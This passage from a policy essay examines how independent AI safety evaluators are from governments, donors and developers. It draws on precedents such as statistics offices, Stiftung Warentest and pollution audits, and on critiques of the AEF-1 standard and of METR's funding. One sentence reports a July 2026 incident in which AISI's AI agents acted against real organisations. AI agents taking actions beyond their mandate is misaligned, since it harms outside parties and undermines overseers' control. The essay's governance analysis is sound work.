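AISI's evaluations therefore clearly meet two of the tests and arguably all three, but this doesn't oblige the government to move them. Gill and Dalton describe a similar case, the Office for Local Government, which was a unit inside a ministry in 2023 even though its work met at least two of the tests. They think the "last resort" rule leads governments to reject public bodies even where one would be the best choice. They would instead ask whether a public body would be more effective, whether the function needs more independence than a department can offer, and whether the benefits justify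 the cost.

Their independence test would exclude functions that need regular input from ministers. AISI can publish evaluations without such input, but probably needs it to advise on national security. The government could split AISI into two bodies, but they would compete for the same scarce staff. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* also notes that some tests depend on classified data, which is easier to handle inside the state.

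A move to arm's-length status is politically unlikely. Turley, a minister, confirmed in a written answer in March 2026 (*Arms Length Bodies*) that the approvals process had not changed and that creating a new body was still a "last resort". In April 2025 the government had already begun reviewing every quango, and said that any that could not justify its existence would be closed, merged or returned to a department (UK government, *Hundreds of quangos to be examined for potential closure*). The Ministry of Defence's *MOD Arm's Length Bodies Reforms* (2026) presents stronger ministerial oversight as a benefit of its changes.

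AISI's supporters could still appeal to the review's principle that some advice should be independent. *Non-departmental Public Bodies* (Gould, 2025) lists this as one of four principles. Another is that ministers should directly control policy decisions that affect the public. An evaluation is advice that should be independent, and publishing it leaves ministers to decide what to do.

Reclassification also explains part of the long decline in the number of British quangos. The Institute for Government's *Public bodies reform* gives the number of non-departmental public bodies as more than 2,000 in 1979 and 237 in 2020. Of the 185 bodies that left the Cabinet Office's database between 2016 and 2019, the government had reclassified 143 and closed only seven without a replacement. British public bodies change legal form quite often, so a body's current form is weak protection unless Parliament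 has written it into law.

### Federally funded centers

All AI evaluators need to persuade companies to share confidential information, a problem that the American federally funded research and development center (FFRDC) addresses. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which governs US government purchasing, an FFRDC can receive government and supplier data, including sensitive and proprietary data, that an ordinary contractor would not see. In return, it must operate in the public interest with objectivity and independence, stay free of organisational conflicts of interest, and fully disclose its affairs to the agency that sponsors it. It may not use its privileged access to compete with private firms.

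These rules make sense for a developer, which has less reason to fear that a tester will build a rival product or sell what it learns. They offer the public much less, because "full disclosure" means disclosure to the sponsoring agency. The same agency decides whether to renew the center's agreement, which can run for no more than five years at a time. The rules therefore address commercial bias but leave the center dependent on the part of government that wants its results.

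People still treat the organisations that run these centers as independent despite this arrangement. The RAND Corporation runs several for the US government and also publishes research under its own name. One of its staff spoke at the launch of the AI Evaluator Forum.

The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* proposes an FFRDC for the Department of Commerce. The laboratory would study how to measure and evaluate AI models and develop benchmarks for international standards. It could recruit from the same pool as industry, which would benefit a department whose present AI institute is small. But the proposal's title describes the laboratory as supporting a particular administration's agenda, so a Chinese developer, or an American critic of that administration, could fairly question whether it would be objective.

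### A national statistics office

Governments have an interest in good economic news, so statistics offices have faced suspicion of political bias for much longer than AI institutes have. Britain responded with the Statistics and Registration Service Act 2007, which created the UK Statistics Authority, a non-ministerial department that answers to Parliament. The Authority runs the Office for National Statistics (ONS), which produces figures, and a separate regulatory arm that checks official statistics against a published code of practice.

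Under the code, professional statisticians decide what to publish and when, and they announce release dates in advance. The law also limits ministers' early access to the figures, normally to 24 hours before publication. In 2017 the ONS went further and largely ended early access to its own statistics. The fixed date counters suspicion of bias because it leaves a minister little time to lobby for changes and makes a missing report obvious.

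The earlier worked example shows how much a similar rule could do for an AI institute. Suppose the institute announces each of 1,000 tests as the test begins, publishes every clean result, and withholds half of its 200 adverse ones. Readers would see 100 announced tests with no published result, and 80 of the models in those tests would have a serious flaw. A missing result would be as alarming as a published warning, so the institute would gain little by suppressing any.

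This effect would be weaker if the institute also withheld some clean results for good reasons. If it withheld 100 of its 800 clean results over security concerns, the chance that an unpublished result showed a flaw would fall to about 43%. That is still more than twice the 20% that a reader would assume before any test. AISI currently aims to publish "where possible" but has no public list of the tests it has started, so readers can't draw such conclusions when it doesn't publish a result.

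Legal independence can fail to protect the officials who publish a public body's findings, as it did in Greece. The country made its statistics office formally independent in 2010, after repeatedly reporting misleading deficits. Andreas Georgiou, the new head, put the 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP, and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, accepted the figure. Greek prosecutors nevertheless pursued him for years over claims that he had inflated it. In 2017 a court gave him a suspended two-year sentence for breach of duty because he had not put the figures to a vote of the office's board.

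Georgiou was able to publish the correct figure, so the safeguard on publication worked. But it did not protect him afterwards, which gave his successors reason to be wary. An AI institute's director would need protection from dismissal or prosecution over an unwelcome finding, particularly if it concerned a company the government was trying to attract.

In October 2023 the Office for National Statistics suspended its usual estimates from the Labour Force Survey because too few people were responding. Its independence from ministers could not make up for the missing data, just as independence can't make up for an evaluator's poor access to a model.

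### Stiftung Warentest

The West German government set up the foundation Stiftung Warentest in 1964 to test goods and services. The foundation publishes the results, with grades and brand names, in its magazines and online. Most of its income comes from sales. The federal government adds a smaller grant, which partly makes up for the advertising revenue that the foundation's statutes forbid. The government also appoints the foundation's administrative council.

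Stiftung Warentest resembles the government-organised NGOs described earlier in who founded it and who appoints its council, but the state's involvement is more open and narrower. Germans can find out who founded it and who pays for it, and the government usually has no stake in which product gets the best rating.

The foundation addresses suspicions of bias mainly by refusing advertising and buying its samples anonymously in ordinary shops. Manufacturers therefore can't punish a bad grade by cancelling an advertisement, send in a specially prepared product, or stop a test by withholding the product.

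AISI can copy these methods only in part. Unreleased models are not on sale, so testing before release will always need the developer's cooperation or a law that compels it. After release, an evaluator could pay for an ordinary account and test the same version that customers use. This would be too late to prevent the release, but the evaluator could publish its findings even if the developer had refused to give it access.

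A dispute over chocolate strained the foundation's reputation. In late 2013 it gave a Ritter Sport hazelnut bar a failing grade, arguing that the label promised natural flavouring when the vanilla-like aroma was artificial. Ritter Sport won an injunction against the claim from a Munich court in January 2014, and an appeal court upheld it that September. The foundation had not proved that the flavouring was artificial.

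The foundation had claimed more than its evidence supported, a mistake that can be explained without suspecting the government or an advertiser. Its rules against commercial influence did not prevent it. However, German courts usually give product testers wide discretion. In 1975 the Federal Court of Justice ruled that a test is lawful if it is neutral, competent and honestly aimed at being correct, even when the manufacturer disagrees with the result. Similar legal protection would help AI evaluators, who evaluate products from companies far richer than a chocolate maker.

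The comparison is weaker when the government has something to gain from the product being tested. A warning about a widely used AI model could threaten a national growth strategy in a way that a warning about a hazelnut bar doesn't. An AI foundation with the same statutes as Stiftung Warentest would therefore need stronger protection from its founder, starting with a council that isn't appointed by a minister.

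### Where other governments put their AI institutes

Other countries have chosen a variety of hosts for their AI institutes, as the following table shows.

| Country | Host | Distance from ministers |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre at Nanyang Technological University | A university employs the researchers, but the state provides the funding and sets the broad purpose |
| Canada | Ministry of innovation; CIFAR, a research charity, runs a research programme | The institute is inside government, and part of its research is outside |
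| France | No separate legal body; existing public agencies and laboratories work together | A service of the prime minister and the economy ministry coordinate the work |
| South Korea | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | A government-funded research institute stands between the AI institute and the ministry |
| Japan | Information-technology Promotion Agency | An administrative agency with its own legal personality hosts it, under the economy ministry |

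Singapore's arrangement probably gives researchers the most familiar protection, because academics expect to publish and a university has its own reputation to lose. But a university that depends on the same government for much of its funding has reasons to be careful. Canada separates the functions more clearly. Researchers with grants through CIFAR can publish criticism without speaking for the state, while the institute itself stays in the ministry and can talk to other governments. However, a CIFAR researcher's paper doesn't show whether the institute's own reports are candid.

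France's institute is hard to abolish because it has little organisation of its own, but this makes it equally hard to hold responsible. If a French evaluation was wrong, several agencies could each blame another. Korea and Japan house their institutes in organisations that already have their own management and staff. This may slow interference in daily work, though ministries still oversee both host organisations.

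These institutes also help write the rules on disclosure. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's blog post *What information should AI evaluators share?* is part of a series by members of the international network of government institutes. It advises evaluators to signal any potential conflict of interest, but it specifically asks them to disclose only their relationship with the developer or deployer. It also includes the network's own organisations among the "impartial third-party entities" suited to keeping test data private.

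Most of the institutes in the series are part of a government or depend on one for money, so a stricter rule would have applied to the authors themselves. An institute such as AISI would lose nothing by adding one line that names the evaluator's main funder and who appoints its director. Readers would learn much more from that line when the evaluator's funding is less well known.

### Proposals for new bodies

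American reformers have concentrated on the relationship between developers and the evaluators they hire. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit private auditors, collect fees from companies that opt in, and assign an auditor to each audit so that developers could not shop around for a lenient auditor.

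The Federation has an unusual reason for not giving the testing to an independent agency. In its view, two Supreme Court decisions have weakened such agencies. *Loper Bright* ended the courts' practice of deferring to an agency's reading of an unclear law, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission, an independent agency. The Federation expects these decisions to increase partisan influence on agencies, so it wants private auditors to do the technical work under federal oversight.

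That puts some distance between politicians and the tests, but the clearinghouse would be exposed to the same partisan influence. An administration that controlled it could withdraw accreditation from an auditor whose findings it disliked, or assign the most sensitive audits to a friendly one. The opt-in fee also leaves out developers that prefer not to join, and they might well be the ones that most need an audit.

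Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, offer the most detailed design. An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a licensed body of experts that checks whether an AI system meets set criteria. Their plan gives rule-making, testing, payment and appeals to different bodies:

- Lawmakers decide which uses of AI need an evaluation, and a standards body sets the criteria.
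- A designation body licenses the IVOs and checks their work, but never evaluates a system itself.
- A separately governed administrator collects compulsory fees from companies, chooses an IVO for each job and pays it for completed work, whatever the result.
- Regulators and courts decide what to do about the findings.

The compulsory fund is clearly better than an opt-in fee, and the plan also makes it harder for a developer to benefit from secrecy. An IVO would register its questions and methods before testing, and could report that it had too little evidence to reach a conclusion. If a company refused access, the IVO would then publicly record the refusal instead of giving the company a pass.

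Under Kalkar and colleagues' proposal, the company and the designation body would receive the full findings, as would a regulator or court if the company had to correct something. The public would get only a structured statement on each evaluation and anonymous, combined results. The statement would give the overall result and its limits, which is more than AISI publishes about most models it tests, but outside experts could not check the reasoning in detail.

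The paper leaves the problem of political bias mostly unsolved. It suggests that a non-governmental designation body might be less exposed to political change, budget limits and government salary caps. It also says that disclosure and recusal work for financial conflicts but that political and ideological conflicts are harder to identify and contain, and it calls for more research on them. Its authors work for evaluation organisations that could benefit from a larger market for evaluation services, so they deserve some credit for being open about this gap.

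American lawmakers have also mostly overlooked independence from government. In the paper's survey of legislation, an Illinois law of July 2026 requires auditors to be financially independent of frontier AI companies, and an Ohio bill requires independence from the AI industry. The survey lists no requirement of independence from governments. Under rules like these, a body funded entirely by a ministry could count as independent. A federal draft would also have CAISI license private evaluators, although Kalkar and colleagues think whoever grants licences should not carry out evaluations.

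The Health Effects Institute, one of the paper's precedents, studies air pollution with joint funding from the US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry. These sponsors often want opposite answers. One committee chooses the research and another reviews the results. An AI evaluator with a similar balance of funders would be harder to accuse of serving either side, provided that neither funder could withdraw without notice.

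Two smaller proposals from Tech Policy Press deal only with funding. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests an independently managed fund with published criteria for who counts as an independent assessor. *NIST Needs an Independent Foundation* supports a foundation alongside NIST, the American standards agency, whose core programmes had lost almost $100m. A foundation could pay for work that Congress neglects, but its donors might include the companies whose models the agency tests.

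In Britain, Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to rely less on early access to American models. They suggest that it support British evaluation firms, turn its open-source testing software Inspect into an industry standard, and help set requirements for firms that evaluate AI for critical infrastructure. The UK Accreditation Service, a separate body, would certify those firms. AISI would then still be useful if a developer shut it out again.

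This plan would give AISI more influence over third-party evaluators without making it more independent of ministers. The government hopes Britain's assurance industry will be worth nearly £20bn a year by 2030, and an institute with a duty to help that industry grow might hesitate to say that the industry's methods don't work. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching AISI's technical staff and would rather the institute did not become a research funder, although it already leads a grant fund.

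A simpler reform would leave AISI where it is and change how it publishes. The Cabinet Office's guidance on new bodies quotes Treasury rules under which a body's independence depends on how it operates rather than its legal form, and is compatible with financial oversight by a department. The government could give AISI's director the final decision on the content and timing of reports, and require AISI to publish a list of its tests with a fixed date for each result. None of this would need a new public body, so the "last resort" rule would not apply. But a minister could easily cancel these arrangements unless they were set out in an act of Parliament.

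## Conflicts of interest when one body holds two roles

An institute could have a conflict of interest even if its director had the final say over publication. For example, it might give a grant to a non-profit evaluator and then join a network in which the two review each other's work. Most modern definitions of a conflict of interest build on one that the political philosopher Dennis Thompson gave in *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (1993), a paper about doctors and medical researchers. He defined it as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as money, tends to unduly influence professional judgment about a primary interest, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research.

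The Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, defined a conflict of interest in *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (2009) as circumstances that create a *risk* of undue influence. People can therefore have a conflict without ever making a biased decision. Thompson had already explained that the rules should apply to honest people too, because outsiders usually can't tell which judgments money has influenced.

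The Institute of Medicine judges the severity of a conflict by how likely undue influence is and how much harm it would do. Undue influence is more likely when the secondary interest is large, the relationship is close and the person has a lot of discretion. AI evaluators have a lot of discretion, since they decide which dangers to test for, how hard to attack a safeguard and when to stop.

The OECD's 2003 guidelines for the public service distinguish actual, apparent and potential conflicts of interest, all of which concern an official's private interests. If the chair of an AI institute owns shares in Anthropic, her conflict is actual when she is deciding how to test Anthropic's models, and potential when she works only on other matters but might later take on that one. If she has sold the shares but the public thinks she still owns them, the conflict is only apparent. Ian Hogarth, who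 chairs AISI, sold his stake in Anthropic after joining, so if people still suspect that he could profit from a favourable report, the conflict is apparent.

### Conflicts without private gain

Organisations, like individuals, can have conflicts of interest. The Institute of Medicine calls a conflict *institutional* when an institution's own financial interests, or those of its senior officials, might distort its decisions. A university that owns part of a drug company and also tests the company's drugs has an institutional conflict, even if none of the scientists running the tests own shares in the company.

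A *conflict of roles* is a clash between two official duties of one body, and it need not involve private gain. The US Atomic Energy Commission had to both promote nuclear power and regulate its safety, until Congress gave the two jobs to separate agencies in 1974. The OECD's definition would not have covered this conflict, because the Commission's officials could have favoured the industry without gaining anything personally.

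State AI institutes are more likely to have a conflict of roles than a financial one. AISI reports on the dangers of AI models, while the taskforce it now works alongside is supposed to use them to promote economic growth. Officials can't resolve this conflict by selling shares or registering their interests. A government can only separate the two duties or limit the power that people with one duty have over people with the other.

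### Three problems from American procurement law

American rules on government contracts offer a more precise way to work out what might go wrong. The US Government Accountability Office, which rules on disputes over federal contracts, set out three categories of organisational conflict in a 1995 decision involving the insurer Aetna:

- *Unequal access to information*: a contractor learns something non-public in one government job that gives it an unfair advantage in competing for another.
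- *Biased ground rules*: a contractor helps to write the specifications for a contract and then competes for it.
- *Impaired objectivity*: a contractor has to judge its own work, or something else in which it has a stake.

These rules bind contractors rather than government agencies, so they apply to a state institute only by analogy. Suppose AISI joins a network of evaluators. It has given one member, an imaginary non-profit called Northgate, a £200,000 grant, a fifth of Northgate's income for the year. AISI staff are helping redraft the network's standard on independence. AISI has also tested an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement, and ministers are asking the model's developer to build a data centre in Britain.

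AISI has unequal access to information because it knows the model's weak points months before the other members do. A contractor might use such knowledge to beat a rival, but in a network the greater danger is that the other members can't check what AISI tells them. If AISI advises them not to test the model's biological knowledge, they can't tell whether AISI has seen reassuring results or wants to avoid an awkward finding. AISI has also read Northgate's confidential plans and budget, which it needed to award the grant.

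Non-profits can have the same advantage over their fellow members. METR (2026) says that AI developers, governments and other research organisations sometimes give it non-public information or access to models. It assigns such information to one of six confidentiality levels under a policy that covers its funding and policy work as well as its relationships with developers.

The ground rules become biased if AISI's staff define independence only as independence from AI developers. AISI would easily meet that definition, and Northgate would not have to disclose its grant. This could happen without the drafters intending it, because people who have worked hard to keep their distance from companies may not think of the government as a source of pressure.

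Evaluators and governments already write rules for their own field. SecureBio co-developed AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, and METR (2025) reports that its own staff contributed. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science writes guidance for third-party evaluators, although its members include governments whose institutes test models themselves. The AI Security Institute defends this work by arguing that agreement among expert institutes makes evaluations easier to compare. That is a good reason to include these institutes in the drafting, but a weaker reason to let them decide what counts as independence.

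GovInsider's *Singapore to certify private sector AI testing firms* describes the AI Verify Foundation as a subsidiary of the state's Infocomm Media Development Authority, and reports that the Foundation will accredit private testing firms and draw up a list of them. The Foundation's members include companies that sell AI tests, so some may seek accreditation from an association they belong to.

The US institute tried a clearer division of labour in an agreement with Scale AI, a company that supplies data and tests to AI developers. Scale AI said the government would create benchmarks and independent organisations would run the tests. Developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute, so the government might see only the favourable ones. The arrangement also depended on Scale remaining independent of developers, but in June 2025 Meta, which develops its own AI models,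 bought a 49% stake in the company.

In the example, Northgate's objectivity is impaired if the network asks it to review AISI's report on the unreleased model, because it knows that a harsh review might cost it a fifth of its income. AISI's objectivity is also in doubt, because its ministers want something from the developer. If both bodies approve the model, readers have less reassurance than two independent approvals would give them.

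Different remedies suit these problems. An internal firewall, which keeps staff with confidential information away from certain work, can reduce an unfair advantage. To prevent biased ground rules, American agencies mainly bar a company that wrote a contract's specifications from competing for it. The Government Accountability Office considers a firewall nearly useless against impaired objectivity, because the whole organisation shares the conflicting interest. A firewall inside Northgate would not change where its money comes from, so the network would have to find another reviewer.

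### What AEF-1 requires

The Forum's standard, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, is about 19 pages long and includes a checklist for evaluators to fill in. SecureBio has described how it meets the standard in its tests of whether models could help someone make a biological weapon.

Section 2.2 requires that the system provider "did not exercise organizational or financial control over the evaluator". AISI would pass this test with any commercial model, since no AI company appoints AISI's director or sets its budget. Ministers do both, and they would arguably be the system provider if AISI tested a tool that the government had built, such as Extract, the planning software based on Gemini.

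SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test and takes no money from others. It discloses which arrangement applies and never accepts funding that depends on the result. AISI doesn't sell tests, so it doesn't have this conflict of interest. But a government could cut an institute's budget after an unwelcome report, even if no agreement made the funding depend on results.

Section 2.4 requires an evaluator to have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation". This wording is broad enough to include a government grant or a minister's negotiations with the developer, but the questions under it are narrower. One is whether evaluation staff also work for the system provider or its direct competitors, and another covers shares that a competitor holds in the evaluator. A ministry is neither a provider nor a competitor, so an evaluator could answer both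 questions honestly without mentioning its government funding.

SecureBio chooses its own methods and controls the analysis and writing of its public reports. Developers see a report before publication and can point out confidential business information, but they can't remove a finding for being unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts anything, it tells readers whether the missing material affects its conclusions. It may consult academics, civil society and governments about what is too dangerous to publish.

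AISI would find this harder because its promise to publish "where possible" doesn't rule out a minister's veto. A rule that stops only developers from deleting unfavourable findings would not prevent such a veto.

SecureBio asks for a version of the model close to the one customers will use, and another without safety filters so that it can measure what the model can do if somebody bypasses them. It discloses which versions it received and says publicly if its access was inadequate. But the British government refuses to give a "running commentary" on AISI's access to models. AISI might therefore find it harder to meet the expectations about openness than those about independence from companies.

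Neither government funding nor government direction disqualifies an evaluator under the control clause. Either can count as a conflict under the general duty of disclosure, but only if the evaluator decides that it is relevant. The Forum could remove this uncertainty by adding a question about whether any government funds the evaluator, appoints its leaders or can delay its reports.

### The letter of September 2026

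The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter of 18 September 2026, signed by more than 100 people, is about evaluators who work inside AI companies and is in some respects stricter than AEF-1. It says that frontier AI companies should not own or govern an embedded evaluator, have other significant commercial business with it, or make any reward depend on its findings. It also says that companies should give the evaluator the same access as their own senior risk assessors, and limit redaction to a fixed period and a few protected interests, such as security and privacy.

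The letter also says evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and be open about their methods, findings and access. But the only outside pressure it guards against is from companies. For example, it calls for protecting evaluators from retaliation by "the companies they embed with", including hostile lawsuits and the loss of funding. It doesn't cover government pressure, such as the White House's request that OpenAI and Anthropic withhold new models from AISI, so a company could meet every condition in the letter and still shut out an evaluator because a government had told it to.

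The condition about commercial business is also awkward to apply to a state institute. AISI sells nothing to Google DeepMind, but other parts of the British government use DeepMind's technology. AISI satisfies the condition if it alone counts as the evaluator, but a critic might reasonably treat the whole government as one organisation. The letter's signatories probably had in mind non-profits and private companies, which seldom have this problem.

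### METR's public funders

METR, one of the best-known non-profit evaluators, is careful about companies' money but has several ties to governments. It lists AISI among its funders and describes itself as AISI's partner. It also belongs to the consortium that NIST hosts, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office, which oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Under that contract, METR advises on how to assess the risk that people lose control of AI systems.

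METR does not accept money from AI companies, and it refuses donations made by their employees or at their direction. Its earlier policy was less strict. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, once wrote that it was open to donations from individual employees if they were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. She gave this as an example of METR's conflicting incentives, along with its free use of companies' models.

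METR still uses a significant amount of that free access. Its *Featured Research* lists 22 risk assessments, 19 of them in partnership with a company. The other three had no company involvement, and all concerned Chinese models from DeepSeek or Alibaba's Qwen family, which anyone can download. METR needs developers' permission to do most of this work, so it still depends on them even though it refuses fees.

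Apollo Research takes the opposite view on fees. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) states that Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay a fair market price. It won't accept pay that depends on the outcome, or grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and it excludes staff with a financial interest from the evaluation concerned. An advantage of this arrangement is that the price is visible, whereas outsiders may struggle to value METR's free tokens. A disadvantage is that a company can stop buying from Apollo if it dislikes the results.

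How much METR's government grant matters depends on what METR is assessing. AISI, which funds METR, has no obvious reason to want it to clear an unsafe model from OpenAI. But if someone asked METR to investigate the July 2026 incident in which AISI's agents acted against real organisations, the grant would be a serious conflict of interest, because an honest report might damage METR's own funder.

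METR's contract with the European AI Office raises the problem of biased ground rules. The European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a July workshop on how independent and well qualified external evaluators should be under the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, and its *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* introduces the workshop's report. So an office that pays METR for advice is also helping to decide which evaluators count as independent. The contract covers technical methods, not the rules for evaluators, and METR discloses it, so the overlap is a reason for care rather than a sign of favouritism.

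### Bak-Coleman's objections

Joe Bak-Coleman, who studies collective behaviour, makes the most detailed criticism of the Forum's independence in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026). The paper argues that the Forum's twelve members have close ties to the companies they want to oversee. Billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities, the charities support evaluators, and staff move among the companies, charities and evaluators. Many of the charities belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do the most good and has funded much of the research on AI risk.

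One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Hedley was previously an adviser at OpenAI and then worked at Longview Philanthropy, a charity linked to effective altruism. Bak-Coleman objects to a structure in which such careers are common, and does not accuse Hedley of bias.

People involved in the Forum responded to Bak-Coleman by pointing him to AEF-1. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026), published five days later, sets out what he thinks it misses. He imagines an evaluator whose sister runs the company under test. Their father has invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the test, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary. Bak-Coleman claims that no specific question on the checklist would reveal any of this.

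#### Past employment and job offers

AEF-1 asks only whether staff *simultaneously* work for the provider or a competitor, so on its face the question misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers. Bak-Coleman contrasts this with the scientific journal *PNAS*, which asks authors about interests from the previous 48 months. He gives three examples:

- One person on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, but the checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment.
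- Tom Cunningham left OpenAI for METR and worked on a report that evaluated OpenAI. The report's AEF-1 checklist does not mention his earlier job.
- Luke Hewitt did consulting work for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, and contributed to the document that accompanied GPT-4o. He later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

This is his best objection, and a question about the previous few years would be easy to add. But section 2.4 requires evaluators to disclose any relevant potential conflict, which clearly includes a job negotiation with the company under test. His source for the Anthropic example is the disclosure section of METR's own report, so METR seems to have told readers about the talks even though the checklist question did not require it. None of the three cases shows that a finding changed.

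Asking only about simultaneous employment can also miss conflicts of interest involving governments. If Transluce reviewed the US institute's work, for example, the question would not reveal that Conrad Stosz of Transluce used to work at the institute.

#### Competitors' stakes

The control clause applies only to the system provider, so, as Bak-Coleman points out, OpenAI could control an evaluator that assesses Anthropic without breaking section 2.2. The evaluator would have to disclose any shares OpenAI held in it, but the standard would not expressly forbid the arrangement. The American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology treat ties to a competing drug maker as relevant when experts write medical guidelines, and limit the votes of experts who have such ties.

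Bak-Coleman's example is Goodfire, a company that studies the internal workings of AI models. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in April 2025, and OpenAI announced it as an embedded assessor in November 2026. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. He is right about the wording of the clause, but Goodfire is an example of a possible conflict of interest, not of control by a competitor.

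A stake like this would give an evaluator a motive to exaggerate flaws rather than hide them. A harsh report by Goodfire on OpenAI would then be somewhat less credible, but a favourable one would not. CAISI has a similar motive when it evaluates Chinese models, although its interest is national rather than financial. AEF-1's questions about competitors would not reveal this interest, because the US government doesn't compete with DeepSeek.

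#### Future access

Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot stop evaluators from softening a report so that companies will invite them back. This problem is real, and NPR also describes a "lopsided power dynamic" between evaluators and companies. A standard that applies only to evaluators can't force a company to invite them back. The Forum's letter addresses retaliation, but companies have to agree to its terms.

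METR's record, however, offers some evidence that an evaluator can criticise a developer and keep working with it. In a May 2026 review, METR (2026) concluded that a risk report from Anthropic did not adequately support its own conclusion, and criticised, among other things, the size and framing of a survey Anthropic had relied on. That September, METR still published an assessment of Claude Opus 5.5 in partnership with Anthropic. A smaller or less famous evaluator may not be able to be as blunt, because Anthropic would attract more attention by excluding METR than by quietly not inviting someone else.

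#### Donors' holdings

His last main objection is that donors to an evaluator can have undisclosed stakes in the AI companies it tests. The equity questions described above don't cover this, because they concern competitors' shares in the evaluator. METR's ban on donations from company employees doesn't cover investors either.

The concern has some basis in public information about METR's donors, who include Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Jaan Tallinn, who has supplied much of the Fund's money, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and Eric Schmidt, a co-founder of Schmidt Sciences, took part in it. Both investments were announced publicly, but a reader could not learn of them from METR's list of funders. The past investments do not establish whether either man still owns shares.

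Bak-Coleman expects defenders to reply that some donors have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles and that former employees have sold their shares. These replies would matter for an actual financial conflict, but he thinks they are inadequate because the public also judges appearances. If he means that selling shares makes no difference, he overstates his case, since a reasonable person would trust someone more after they had given up the chance to profit.

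### Donors, governments and the reasonable outsider

Bak-Coleman considers an evaluator independent if a reasonable outsider would see it as free from undue influence and bias. He finds support for this test in METR's conflict policy, which requires staff to write down the full details of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable person outside METR would have "materially less trust in the assessment" after reading them. He then asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity named "Carboniferous Giving" funded the evaluators.

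A government that funds an AI safety institute may have a conflict of interest like that of an energy ministry that wants more drilling but also pays the inspectors of oil rigs, chooses their director and decides which hazards they look for. A reasonable outsider would probably worry about that at least as much as about a charity whose founder owned oil shares. Like a donor, a minister can withdraw funding, but a minister can also rename a state institute, move it to another department and change its agenda.

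The test should therefore be harder on governments than on donors if it concerns control, but it is harder on donors if it concerns personal profit, because ministers don't usually gain financially when an AI company does well. Bak-Coleman has applied it mainly to private money. His first essay describes ties among companies, charities and evaluators but does not discuss METR's income from AISI or the European AI Office.

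Other critics are more suspicious of the state. In May 2026 the White House was considering having intelligence officials review new AI models, and a working group of officials and industry executives would develop the options. Hatheway (2026) argued in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a group designed with the companies under review would not be independent, and that a federal review shaped by intelligence agencies and technology companies would be no better than relying on chief executives' discretion.

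The answer also depends on who the outsider is. A British reader might see AISI as her government's protection against American companies, while a Chinese developer might see it as part of a rival bloc. Under METR's wording, its staff have to imagine a reasonable person. They would learn more by asking people outside their circle, including some who distrust governments and some who distrust technology billionaires.

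### Whether disclosure helps

Both AEF-1 and METR's policy rely heavily on disclosure. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested the effects of disclosure in an experiment with students. Some students estimated the value of coins in a jar that they saw only briefly and from a distance. Others examined the jar closely and advised them. Advisers without a conflict of interest earned more when the estimate was accurate, while advisers with one earned more when it was high.

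Advisers without a conflict suggested about $16.50 on average, those with a hidden conflict about $20, and those with a disclosed conflict about $24. Estimators discounted the advice by about $6 when the conflict was disclosed and $3 when it was hidden, but disclosure had raised the advice by $4. Their average estimate was therefore about $18 with disclosure, compared with $17 without it, and they earned less while the advisers earned more.

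Cain and colleagues suggest that disclosing a conflict of interest can make advisers feel freer to exaggerate, because they have given fair warning. Advisers may also exaggerate to offset how much they expect recipients to discount their advice. Recipients know they should discount the advice but not by how much, and the figure they have heard still influences them.

The experiment is only a partial guide to AI evaluation. Its advisers were anonymous students with no reputation to protect, and they could not refuse the conflict. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) reports later experiments in which advisers could refuse, and the prospect of disclosure led more of them to do so. Disclosure may therefore do more good by discouraging evaluators from taking money that creates a conflict than by helping readers correct for it.

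A state institute can't gain credibility by turning down its main funder. Its readers already know that the government pays for it, so they would learn more from a specific disclosure, such as that ministers were negotiating with a developer while the institute tested that developer's model. Even then, readers would have to guess how much to discount the institute's report.

### Changing who pays

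Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a stronger remedy in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to have their pollution audited each year, but they chose and paid the auditors themselves. The study covered 473 factories over two years and randomly placed about half of them under new rules:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
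- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee.
- Other technicians repeated a random sample of the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings had been accurate.

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particulate pollution, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. If all the violations they reported were real, the auditors missed or hid about 88% of violations. That is worse than the incompetent but honest evaluator in the earlier worked example, which missed 80% of serious flaws. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories they audited reduced their pollution.

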